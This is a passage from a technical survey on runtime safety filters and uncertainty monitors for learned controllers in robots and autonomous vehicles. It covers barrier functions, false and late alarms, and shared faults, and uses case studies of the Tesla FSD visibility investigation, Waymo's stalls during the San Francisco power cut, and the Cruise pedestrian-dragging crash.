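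If even the old plan fails, the filter needs a way to recover. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second planning problem with soft constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back towards the states where the original filter works. This guarantees an eventual return under the model's assumptions, but a car, for example, can still hit something on the way.

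Soft constraints can also weaken a filter when a permitted action exists, as the quadratic penalty on slack did in the barrier filter. Schoellig and colleagues explain that a large enough *linear* penalty avoids this in convex problems, because the filter then uses slack only when no permitted action exists. For a barrier filter with a shortfall *s* and unlimited control, the penalty per unit of slack must be at least s/‖G‖², which is 400 when s = 1 and ‖G‖ = 0.05.

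### Switching back without chattering

An adaptive envelope should also relax, but the simplest proofs cover only systems that never return to normal operation. The taxiing framework, for example, does not allow a return after a fault. In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019), to leave the region that the backup can handle, the main controller must be able to supply a sequence of actions that leads back. If it fails to supply one, the software follows the last stored sequence, and the backup then runs permanently.

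Allowing a return introduces a stability problem. If the alarm threshold is 6 and the score hovers around 6, small fluctuations can make the controller switch modes several times a second. Hysteresis uses two thresholds, for example 6 to raise the alarm and 4 to clear it, so that small fluctuations no longer cause repeated switching. A minimum dwell time keeps the system in one mode for a set period after each switch.

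Dwell time matters even if both controllers are stable. Suppose that under either controller, the car's deviation from the desired motion satisfies

deviation after time t ≤ M e^(−λt) × initial deviation.

The factor M allows for a temporary increase before the deviation dies away. If switches come too quickly, the deviation can increase repeatedly without recovering in between. It is certain to shrink from one switch to the next if the dwell time exceeds ln(M)/λ, which is about 2.2 seconds for M = 3 and λ = 0.5 per second.

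A safety layer can't make the car wait 2.2 seconds before it brakes, because at 20 m/s the car would travel 44 m. The dwell time should therefore apply only to the backup, and the main controller must hand over control immediately. The main controller may then run so briefly that it adds a factor of M and has no time to reduce it, so the backup has to offset two factors of M. The minimum time in the backup becomes 2 ln(M)/λ, or 4.4 seconds.

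This calculation assumes that both controllers drive the car toward the same motion. If the main controller drives it toward 20 m/s and the backup drives it toward a stop, dwell time limits how often the car switches between them but can't make its speed settle.

The signal can also depend on what the car does. A car might always see 40 m of clear road, but have ε = 0 below 18 m/s and ε = 10 m above it because of motion blur. The car speeds up toward its 20 m/s limit until it passes 18 m/s, where the limit drops to 17.3 m/s, and then slows down until it is below 18 m/s and the limit returns to 20 m/s. Hysteresis would make these swings slower but wider. If ε instead rose smoothly with speed, some speed would equal its own limit, and the car could settle there if the software reacted quickly enough.

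### Small errors and small violations

Invariance either holds or fails, but an error that slightly exceeds the margin often does little harm. Input-to-state safety formalizes this. As defined in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021), a system is input-to-state safe if an enlarged safe set is forward invariant. The enlarged set grows with the size of the disturbance and shrinks to the original set when the disturbance is zero. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) gives conditions on a barrier function for this property.

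If the car at 10 m/s, with the barrier condition ḣ ≥ −0.5h, brakes 0.5 m/s² less than the filter commands, the effect is the same as 1 m/s of slack, and *h* can drop to −2 m. The engineers can compensate by starting the envelope 2 m earlier.

They can also make the filter demand more. Let *w* be a disturbance that adds to the control, with size at most W, and let σ be a positive constant. The stronger condition is

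F + Gu ≥ −kh + ‖G‖²/σ.

The disturbance changes ḣ by Gw, which is at least −‖G‖²/σ − σW²/4. The −‖G‖²/σ term cancels the extra term in the condition, so *h* never falls below −σW²/(4k). With σ = 4, the car's worst violation shrinks from 2 m to 0.5 m, and the filter requires 0.5 m/s² more braking at 10 m/s. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) similarly completes the square to derive a condition for disturbances in a humanoid robot's control inputs.

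The car must still be able to brake as hard as the filter requires when it is outside its original safe set. At h = −2 m and 10 m/s, the first filter requires 5.5 m/s² of braking. If the brakes can deliver only 5 m/s², the bound of −2 m no longer holds. Maintaining the bound under a small, lasting error therefore also requires some braking in reserve.

The corresponding stability property, input-to-state stability, limits how far a system ends up from its desired motion. In Schoellig and colleagues' definition, this limit is the sum of a term that fades with time and a term that depends on the largest disturbance. For example, if a lane-keeping controller removes a tenth of the car's offset at each step and errors add at most 2 cm per step, the car ends up within 20 cm of the lane centre, though it may not settle exactly on it.

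### Where a barrier filter gets stuck

A safety filter can keep a system safe but prevent it from reaching its goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) shows that adding a barrier filter to a stabilising controller can create unwanted equilibria, which are states other than the goal where the system comes to rest. Some are stable, so the system returns to them after a small push. This can happen even when the safe set is convex. Filters can also produce unbounded trajectories and limit cycles, in which the system repeats the same motion forever.

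Suppose a robot moves in whatever direction its software commands, and its controller always heads straight for the goal. If a round obstacle is centered on the robot's path, the filter reduces the forward motion to zero as the robot reaches the edge, where the correction exactly cancels the proposed action. The filter adds no sideways motion because the permitted action closest to the proposed one is to stop.

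With a round obstacle, this equilibrium is unstable. A robot slightly to one side slides further around the obstacle and eventually gets past. At a long flat wall, however, the controller keeps pulling the robot sideways towards the point on the wall closest to the goal and holds it there.

A larger margin can trap a robot on an obstacle course it could otherwise get through. Suppose two round obstacles, each with a radius of 1 m, stand with a 1 m gap between them. A margin of more than 0.5 m on each closes the gap and creates a notch between the enlarged circles. If the goal lies behind the gap, the robot drives into the notch and stays there, because moving along either circle would first take it further from the goal. Yun and Azizan's race car deadlocked much more often with the larger ensemble margin, and those deadlocks may have a similar cause.

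Waiting doesn't necessarily help. A stopped robot keeps seeing nearly the same image, so a novelty score that was high when it stopped will probably stay high. Adaptive conformal inference, by contrast, narrows the margin after a run of hits, and predictions are usually easy when nothing moves, so the robot may start moving again. But hits recorded while standing still are weak evidence that it is safe to move. A planner that searches for a route around both obstacles would be a better way out of the notch.

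### What each guarantee requires

Guarantees with the same percentage can mean different things. If a whole run is safe with 95% probability, at most one run in 20 should contain a violation. If 95% of steps are safe in the long run, *every* run of 1,000 steps could contain about 50 violations. Schoellig and colleagues describe another form, common in reinforcement learning, that limits the expected total cost of violations. If each violation counts as 1 and the limit is 0.05, at most 5% of runs can contain one, but we could infer little about any particular run from a limit of 50.

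| Guarantee | Method | What it promises | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Braking reserve | *h* never falls below zero | ε covers the error and never grows faster than v(a_max/a − 1) |
| Worst-case | Köhler and colleagues | A valid plan at every step | The first set contains the true parameters, disturbances stay within their bound, and the set only shrinks |
| Worst-case | *Adaptive MPC under Time Varying Uncertainty* | A valid plan at every step | Parameters change no faster than the planner allows for |
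| Worst-case, with an enlarged safe set | Input-to-state safety | Violations no larger than a known limit | A bounded disturbance and enough control outside the original set |
| Probability for a whole run | Wabersich and Zeilinger | No violation at any step | A valid first plan, and an error bound that holds at every step with the stated probability |
| Probability for a whole run | *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* | No violation during a run of limited length | A valid first plan, accurate backup measurements, faults like those in calibration, and no return to normal operation |
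| Long-run average | Cherenson and Panagou | The target share of planning periods is safe | A permitted action at every step and a known limit on how fast the disturbance changes |

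## What goes wrong when the signal is wrong

An adaptive envelope depends on a signal that should rise when the learned component is wrong, and this signal can fail in several ways. In a silent error, the component is wrong but the signal stays low, so the envelope stays wide. A late signal rises after the system has lost the room to recover. A false alarm tightens the envelope when nothing is wrong, so the system slows down, stops or hands over control. In a self-inflicted error, the safety layer's interventions take the system into states that its training or calibration data don't cover. In a shared error, a single cause makes both the learned component and the monitor that checks it wrong.

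### Silent errors on a slippery patch

In *When World Models Lie*, John Cao and Somil Bansal tested two earlier adaptive filters on the slippery patch, where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicted. The car crashed both with UNISafe, which treats ensemble disagreement as a kind of failure, and with ACoFi, which raises its switching threshold after overestimating safety.

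UNISafe's ensemble continued to agree, and a map of its disagreement across positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between the patch and normal ground. ACoFi's residual stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the patch, which means that the safety value after each step was at least as high as the filter had predicted, even as the car approached the obstacle. As a result, the threshold didn't rise in time.

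The residual compares two outputs of the same learned value function, so it measures self-consistency rather than accuracy. A car turning at 1 radian per second follows a circle with a radius of 1 m at 1 m/s and 1.5 m at 1.5 m/s. A value function trained on normal ground assigns values as if the car could still turn within 1 m. If this makes the value 0.5 too high both before and after a step, subtracting one value from the other removes the error. The residual can therefore reveal only errors that change from step to step.

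### The worst state within the observed error

The remedy of Cao and Bansal uses the gap between predicted and observed latent states. ACI turns the record of past gaps into a radius *q*. The filter then searches for the least safe state *z* within that radius of the next predicted state ẑ:

V̄(ẑ) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ min(q, q_max).

The backup takes over if V̄ is at or below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the predicted state has a value of 1.2, but a state within the radius has a value of 0.1. An ordinary filter would allow the action, but this one would intervene. On the slippery patch, the growing radius triggered the backup early enough to avoid the crash.

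The cap q_max comes from calibration runs in familiar conditions. It keeps the search away from latent states that don't correspond to anything physical, but it also stops the radius from growing beyond roughly the largest errors in those runs, and an unfamiliar situation may cause larger ones. The method makes the car more cautious on the patch, but it doesn't correct the value function V to account for the wider turning circle.

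In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 3,000 scripted runs, 1,286 of them failures. With only the model's natural errors, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the other filters'. They then added mismatches by changing the model's assumed time step or delaying its camera images. Their filter now had the highest success rate, and far fewer failures than ACoFi or a filter that avoids only known failures. UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the task unfinished.

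In the hardware test, a robot arm had to use a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 successful and 20 failed command sequences with each of four filters in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. A rescue was a run in which the filter prevented a previously failed sequence from failing again.

Every filter made many rescues in familiar conditions. When the recorded commands jerked the tomato out of the pan, ACoFi and the filter for known failures prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter still made many rescues. In the third condition, the world model received images that were ten steps (about two thirds of a second) old. The best of the other filters then made 50% fewer rescues than the new one. Cao and Bansal suspect that UNISafe responded too weakly because old images still look like the training images. The prediction gap stayed high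 because the images lagged behind the motion the model predicted.

Checking timestamps would detect such a delay more directly. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out that a newly computed estimate can depend on old sensor data, so software should judge the estimate's freshness by when the sensor took the measurement. For a car at 20 m/s, an image two thirds of a second old makes a stationary obstacle appear 13 m too far away.

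The filter reacts only after an error has appeared, and Cao and Bansal state that it gives no formal safety guarantee. Their theorem only loosely limits how often the gap exceeds the radius. With the settings for the simulated arm, the limit is 47% of the steps in a 100-step run, and it holds with 95% probability. The theorem also assumes that the run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, which a new slippery patch would violate.

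### Objects that the detector never reports

A detector that misses a pedestrian produces no output for that pedestrian, so there is no confidence score to check. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tried to predict such misses for a lidar detector on recorded city driving. They counted a frame as an error if the detector missed any road user in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide in front of the car, which happened in 15% of test frames.

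The detector's highest confidence score did worse than chance as a warning, with an AUROC of 0.436, probably because crowded frames contain more missed objects but also more confident detections. A monitor that tracked the network's internal activity over four frames reached 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a single-frame version.

To catch 95% of the error frames, the better monitor would also have to flag 75.9% of the good ones. It would then raise an alarm in 79% of all frames, and 18% of those alarms would be correct, compared with 15% for random alarms. A safety layer that needs to catch nearly every error would gain almost nothing from this signal.

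### Alarms that come too late

Suppose a car at 20 m/s is 50 m from a stopped lorry that its perception has missed. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs 40 m to stop, so a warning within half a second prevents the crash. If the warning comes after one second, the car hits the lorry at 10 m/s, but most tests would count that warning as correct too.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured how long recovery remains possible with vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. During each simulated run, they saved the complete state every few steps. They restarted from each saved state many times, either letting the VLA continue or first running a scripted recovery in which the arm pauses, releases any object it holds and retracts. They counted a state as recoverable if the estimated chance of success was at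 least 50%.

In one set of 66 failed runs, only 14 contained a state from which continuing would have been good enough. Allowing the scripted recovery as an alternative raised that number to 34, and the last recoverable state came at a median of step 64 out of 220. A monitor that counted the steps since the arm last moved appreciably detected 88% of the failures, but on average at step 133. The monitor's design is only part of the problem, because the opportunity to recover often ends early. An alarm at a random time would have come too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures.

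Common test scores can hide this problem. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan et al., 2026) compared published monitors with a clock that used no sensors and raised an alarm after a fixed number of steps. On a block-pushing task, the clock had a balanced accuracy of 0.971, compared with 0.712 for FIPER, a monitor based on unfamiliar images and uncertain actions. The clock scored well because successful runs stopped at success while every failed run continued to the 38-step limit, so an alarm set later than most successes was almost always right. In 816 new runs with another VLA, changing only the rule for ending a run raised the clock's score from 0.500 to 0.965.

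A score that gives less credit for later alarms is more informative. Across five tasks, the clock never significantly beat FIPER on such a score. The results in *ReAP* (2026) also show that a more accurate monitor can score worse when timing counts. On a cloth-folding task, its monitor had a higher balanced accuracy than a rival called SAFE (0.713 against 0.688) but a lower time-weighted score (0.603 against 0.624). *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) measures the delay directly. In its worst case, on unfamiliar tasks, SAFE's alarms came an average of 27% of the run's length after the failure had begun.

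Lowering the alarm threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) treats this tradeoff as a quickest change detection problem, which balances the delay in detecting a change against the rate of false alarms before it.

### A false alarm every ten seconds

At ten frames per second, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame raises 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds on average. If a real hazard occurs once in 100 hours, the monitor raises 36,000 false alarms for every correct one, even if it never misses a hazard. If each alarm slows the car for three seconds, the car spends up to 18 minutes of every hour driving slowly when it doesn't need to. Sudden slowing can also cause a collision with the car behind.

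The simplest remedy is to require several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, requiring three in a row would reduce them from 360 an hour to about one every 28 hours. It would also delay a real alarm by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 4 m. In practice, the improvement is smaller because whatever causes a false alarm in one frame is usually still there in the next. *LSRE* (2025) reports that a filter with hysteresis cut the share of frames with a false alarm from 8.29% to 0.98% in half an hour of normal simulated driving.

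Counting events makes more sense than counting frames, because one confusing scene can cause many consecutive alarms. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts events for four driving networks, checking their plans against recorded traffic. With one false-alarm event every two minutes, its best monitor detected between 34% and 54% of the situations in which a plan would have led to a collision. Detecting 71% to 84% required a false alarm every 30 seconds. The test had only 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure a false-alarm rate that a passenger might accept, such as one an hour.

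*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole run rather than for each frame. At 1% per frame, a 20-second run would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm if frames were independent. The method accumulates evidence against the learned barrier function over time and can limit the chance for the whole run to a chosen level, such as 5%. Gathering enough evidence takes time, so the method may react more slowly to a real failure.

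How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how often failures occur and what an alarm costs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues work this out for a robot that stops and starts the task again after each alarm. Stopping saves money overall only if the share of good runs that it interrupts stays below

f* = (p/(1 − p)) · d · c · s / R.

Here *p* is the share of runs that would fail, *d* the share of those that the monitor detects, *c* the penalty for one time step, *s* the average number of steps saved by stopping a failing run early, and R the extra penalty for restarting a run that would have succeeded. For the monitor that counted steps without movement, *p* was 13.7% and f* was 1.0%. Its false-alarm rate was 7.25%, so ignoring it would have been better. Even a detector that stopped every failing run at the first step would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate stayed below a limit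 of between 2.0% and 3.3%.

Another monitor, a learned one, averaged a 26.5% false-alarm rate on new data after being set to 5%. The same type of monitor did save money in some tests where failures were more common, including one with a 34% failure rate. These calculations count only time and restarts, since every failure was a task that ran out of time. A monitor that prevents injuries could justify many more false alarms.

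Frequent alarms left tasks unfinished in UNISafe's vase simulation. The ensemble disagreement repeatedly crossed the threshold, so the backup kept taking over and the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal suggest that varied contacts and a larger choice of actions made the networks disagree more often than in the car simulation. The hardware test could not reveal this problem because the arm was replaying recorded commands.

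### Errors that interventions cause

The backup can also create the unfamiliar situations that set off the alarm. A policy that learns from demonstrations is trained only on the states the demonstrators visited. If a filter pushes a robot arm sideways to avoid a person, the policy may have to continue from a position that appears in none of the demonstrations.

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on three simulated tasks with an object moving across the table. The policy completed 91% of runs without a filter, ignoring safety, and 4% with a control barrier function filter.

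Their alternative slows or stops the arm along the path the policy chose, after checking that the arm can stop before any possible contact. This kept the success rate at 69%, or 72% under a looser rule that allowed gentle contact. They also left speed out of the policy's inputs, so slowing or stopping the arm doesn't give the policy unfamiliar inputs. With this method, the arm waits forever if an obstacle permanently blocks its path.

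Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, studied that case on a real arm. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer, with an obstacle on the direct path in every run. Without a filter, the arm collided in every run. A barrier filter prevented every collision, but π0.5 then completed each task only once in 20 runs.

They then replaced 150 of the 200 training demonstrations for each task. One set showed people doing the task along varied curved paths with no obstacle, and another showed them going over or around an obstacle. The table gives the share of 20 runs that finished the task without a collision.

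| Training and filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct paths, with filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, with filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Paths around obstacles, with filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The varied demonstrations taught the policy how to continue after an intervention, but the filter was still needed. On the sponge task without a filter, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of runs after training on varied paths and in 65% after training on paths around obstacles. With obstacles unlike those in training, these figures fell to 50% and 35%. The filter was not adaptive, but an adaptive one could cause the same problem and add another, because an intervention that makes the scene look less familiar would raise the uncertainty signal and make the filter intervene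 more.

Interventions can also invalidate the error margin. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* explains that when other people react to a robot, every change to its policy breaks the exchangeability that the margin relies on. Suppose engineers calculate a margin of 2 m from prediction errors measured while a car drives without one. If other drivers' reactions add half a metre of error for each metre of margin, the margin rises to 3 m after one recalibration, then 3.5 m, and converges to 4 m. If each metre instead adds 1.2 m of error, the margin grows without limit.

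Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, prove that repeated calibration settles if the response is weak enough, as in the first case. Their simulations show that calibrating only once can make the margin too wide or too narrow. With two vehicles, one of which used a margin, true positions fell outside the margin 0.3% of the time, against a target of 15%. The vehicles never collided, but the wide margin caused deadlocks, and the success rate was 90.5%. With three vehicles, all using margins, the miss rate was 40.4%, against a target of 10%.

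Alternately retraining the predictor and recalibrating the margin raised the success rate to 97% with both two and three vehicles. With three vehicles, the miss rate fell to 7.1% and the collisions disappeared, but with two, the collision rate rose from zero to 1.5%. When the margins were recalibrated without retraining in the three-vehicle test, they settled but started to change again after more rounds. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that proofs of this kind establish where the process ends up but don't guarantee coverage after each round, which matters if the rounds take place on public roads.

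### Faults shared by the component and its monitor

One fault can make both a system and its cross-check wrong, as happened on an aircraft with no learned components. In November 2014, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing out of Bilbao. It had three vanes to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. Two of them froze at about 4.5° eight minutes after take-off, according to the *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, the German air accident investigators.

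To prevent a stall, the flight computers push the nose down if the angle of attack exceeds a limit. The limit falls as the aircraft flies faster, and the frozen readings exceeded it once it fell to 4.2°. The protection became active when the co-pilot switched off the autopilot. The nose dropped and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute before the captain stopped the descent by pulling the stick fully back.

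The computers also compare each vane with the average of the three and reject any that deviates too far. About a minute after the protection became active, they rejected the third vane, the only one still working. A fault message named the same vane. The crew first switched off its data unit, which changed nothing. The protection stopped only when they switched off one of the units connected to a faulty vane, and they landed safely. The US Department of Transportation later published a rule requiring airlines to replace certain vanes. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an earlier case, a fatal A320 crash near Perpignan in 2008, in which two vanes froze after water had entered them during rinsing.

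Comparing three sensors protects against one faulty sensor, but it can make matters worse if two fail in the same way. An ensemble has the same weakness, as in the earlier example of the misplaced cyclists. If the test data contain the same wrong labels, testing won't reveal the error either.

The coincident-failure ratio is how often two components fail together divided by how often they would if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) uses it for AI models that write and test software, and it also works for a perception network and its monitor. Suppose the network fails in 1% of cases and the monitor in 5%. If their failures were independent, both would fail in 0.05% of cases, so if both actually fail in 0.5%, the ratio is 10. Measuring the ratio takes a lot of data, since at a joint failure rate of 0.05% one would need 20,000 test cases to see about ten joint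 failures. The paper also warns that buying the two models from different vendors may not reduce joint failures much, because vendors often train on the same data.

A separate sensor can remove some shared causes of failure. Radar still works when the camera lens is dirty, and its distance measurements don't depend on how someone labelled cyclists in the training data. But fog can affect a camera and a laser scanner at once. An extra sensor also won't help the car predict that a pedestrian is about to run into the road if neither the prediction network nor its monitor has learned from such cases.

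The system also needs a rule for when two monitors disagree. Suppose each monitor misses 5% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of frames, and their errors are independent. If either one can trigger braking, the car misses 0.25% of hazards, but the false-alarm rate nearly doubles to about 2%. If both must agree, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01%, but the car misses almost 10% of hazards.

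The fallback also needs to be independent. *Physical AI* warns that a shared failure in sensing, modelling or timing can undermine both the decision to allow an action and the fallback. For example, a car whose camera may be unreliable can't safely pull onto the hard shoulder if it needs the same camera to check that the shoulder is empty.

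## Evidence from road vehicles in service

A company can respond to uncertainty before a trip by limiting where and in what weather a commercial road vehicle may drive. On the road, the vehicle can slow down, alert a driver, request help from remote staff, or bring itself to a minimal-risk condition, usually a stop out of traffic. Companies publish little about the signals that trigger these responses, so most of the evidence comes from crashes, recalls and regulators' letters.

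### What companies disclose

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, was unusually open about its fallbacks. Its 2022 safety report ranked five degraded states, which the engineering firm Exponent later reproduced in an investigation for Cruise.

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless malfunction | Keeps working until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter driving limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
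| 3 | A malfunction that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually to a stop while steering away from places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

State 2 is close to an adaptive envelope. From state 3 on, the car stops, and the more capability it has lost, the worse its stopping place may be.

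All five states respond to malfunctions. A network on working hardware can misread a scene without malfunctioning in this sense, so the car can remain in its normal state while its perception is wrong.

Waymo and Tesla disclose less. Waymo's robotaxis sometimes send remote staff requests to confirm a decision, but the company's account of these requests omits what triggers them and how often they occur. Tesla's driver-assistance system is supposed to warn the driver when camera visibility is poor. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had to ask Tesla by letter for the warning's thresholds and error counts.

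### Tesla's impaired cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also added a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when conditions such as glare, fog or dust impair the cameras. This system serves as an uncertainty signal, and the driver serves as the backup controller.

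NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, and had upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002. An engineering analysis typically precedes a recall, and this one covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA was also checking whether six more crashes were related, according to Fox 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which cites Reuters.

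NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) presents the regulator's findings so far. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In additional crashes identified from Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Glare could plausibly cause both failures at once, because a camera-only system uses the same washed-out images to detect vehicles and to judge visibility.

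At 30 m/s, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² can avoid a stationary vehicle only if the alert comes at least 4.5 seconds before the car would reach it.

Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, though that does not necessarily mean it would have prevented them.

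According to NHTSA's opening summary (2026), the engineering analysis concentrates on whether the system can detect degradation and alert the driver in time to respond. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for the figures needed to judge this. For two versions of a component called Vision Failsafe, the regulator requested the classification threshold, the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and the number of examples with fog, glare or dust in the data. These requests suggest that the component is a trained classifier with an adjustable cutoff. NHTSA also asked how much time passes between an obscurity coming into view, the system recognising it, the alert, and the handover to the driver.

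NHTSA also asks which updates since April 2023 reduced false detections and the unnecessary braking they cause, and whether those updates made the detector miss more. Another question is why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A driver looking at the road or a phone could easily overlook a silent yellow message, even if the detector worked perfectly.

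Tesla had until 12 August to reply. In early December 2026 the investigation was apparently still open, and neither Tesla nor NHTSA had announced a recall over it.

The nine crashes show that FSD can keep driving with impaired cameras and give no useful warning. They don't show how often this happens, because NHTSA has no count of the times the detector worked. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help, but it believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The crashes also don't show that radar would have prevented them, although NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

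### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power and many traffic lights went dark. Videos showed Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what happened during the power outage. The company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that tow truck operators spent hours removing cars, and that Mayor Daniel Lurie said the city had heard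 of Waymos blocking emergency vehicles. Lurie called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the roads. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a backlog can form. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and its remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car asks for help once an hour, the staff get about 13 requests a minute and can keep up. Now suppose a power cut makes each car ask after every 15 minutes of driving. With all 800 cars moving, that would be about 53 requests a minute. The queue therefore grows until 200 cars are standing still, because the 600 still moving produce the 40 requests a minute that the staff can answer. Each stop then lasts about five minutes.

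Measuring the false-alarm rate one car at a time would not reveal this problem, because a power cut makes the whole fleet uncertain at once. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and reports that they worked well in smaller outages.

After the power cut, Waymo began to give its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". In the example, halving the number of requests would eliminate the queue. However, Waymo doesn't report how many of the checks had prevented a mistake, so outsiders can't tell how much less safe, if at all, the update made the cars. The case shows that cars can block a road by asking for help, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to be uncertain.

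Stopping is more dangerous on a freeway. In August 2026, *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) described a Model 3 that another vehicle hit from behind while it was stationary on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, with driver assistance engaged. A similar crash had killed a driver in Florida weeks earlier. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026). The software may have stopped the cars as a precaution, but a fault or the drivers could also have stopped them.

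### The Cruise pullover

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her at 8.3 m/s (18.6 mph), ran over her and stopped. About 0.05 s later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 6 m.

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by which side of the car had been hit. According to Exponent, a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but the software classified this one as a side impact. It relied on objects that the lidar had tracked just before the collision, when only the pedestrian's raised leg, bent towards the next lane, was in the lidar's view. After a side impact, the software was meant to stop the car in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map made the software treat the position as unacceptable.

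Exponent found no hardware or software faults that could have contributed, and the car was not in a degraded state before the collision. It entered one only 5.8 seconds after the impact, when a wheel had slipped because the pedestrian's body was resisting the car's motion. The degraded state brought the car to a halt. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 30 m. The monitor that limited the harm was therefore checking the wheels and did not detect the person under the car.

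As with the drone's parachute, the right choice depends on how bad each mistake would be. If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should stay where it is whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds 0.1%. The car's tracking of the pedestrian had become intermittent before the impact, which was a reason for doubt. Exponent's report redacts much of how the software estimated the side of impact, so it is unclear whether that estimate included a measure of confidence.

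Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for remote staff, who connected within five seconds, by which time it was already pulling over. He suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that moved so soon. The power cut that affected Waymo's cars shows the risk of waiting for remote staff. A rule could reasonably treat the two cases differently, since a car that has just hit something has much more reason to wait than one at a dark traffic light.

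Koopman also objects to the term "minimal risk condition". The standard that defines it requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. He thinks a car should establish where all nearby pedestrians are, including any under the car, before it moves to reach that condition.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. That range would be hard to narrow even with a large fleet's driving record. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in a period beginning in 2023, according to the California Assembly. Over that distance, the expected number of such collisions would be about six at Cruise's higher rate, while at the lower rate the chance of having none would be 54%.

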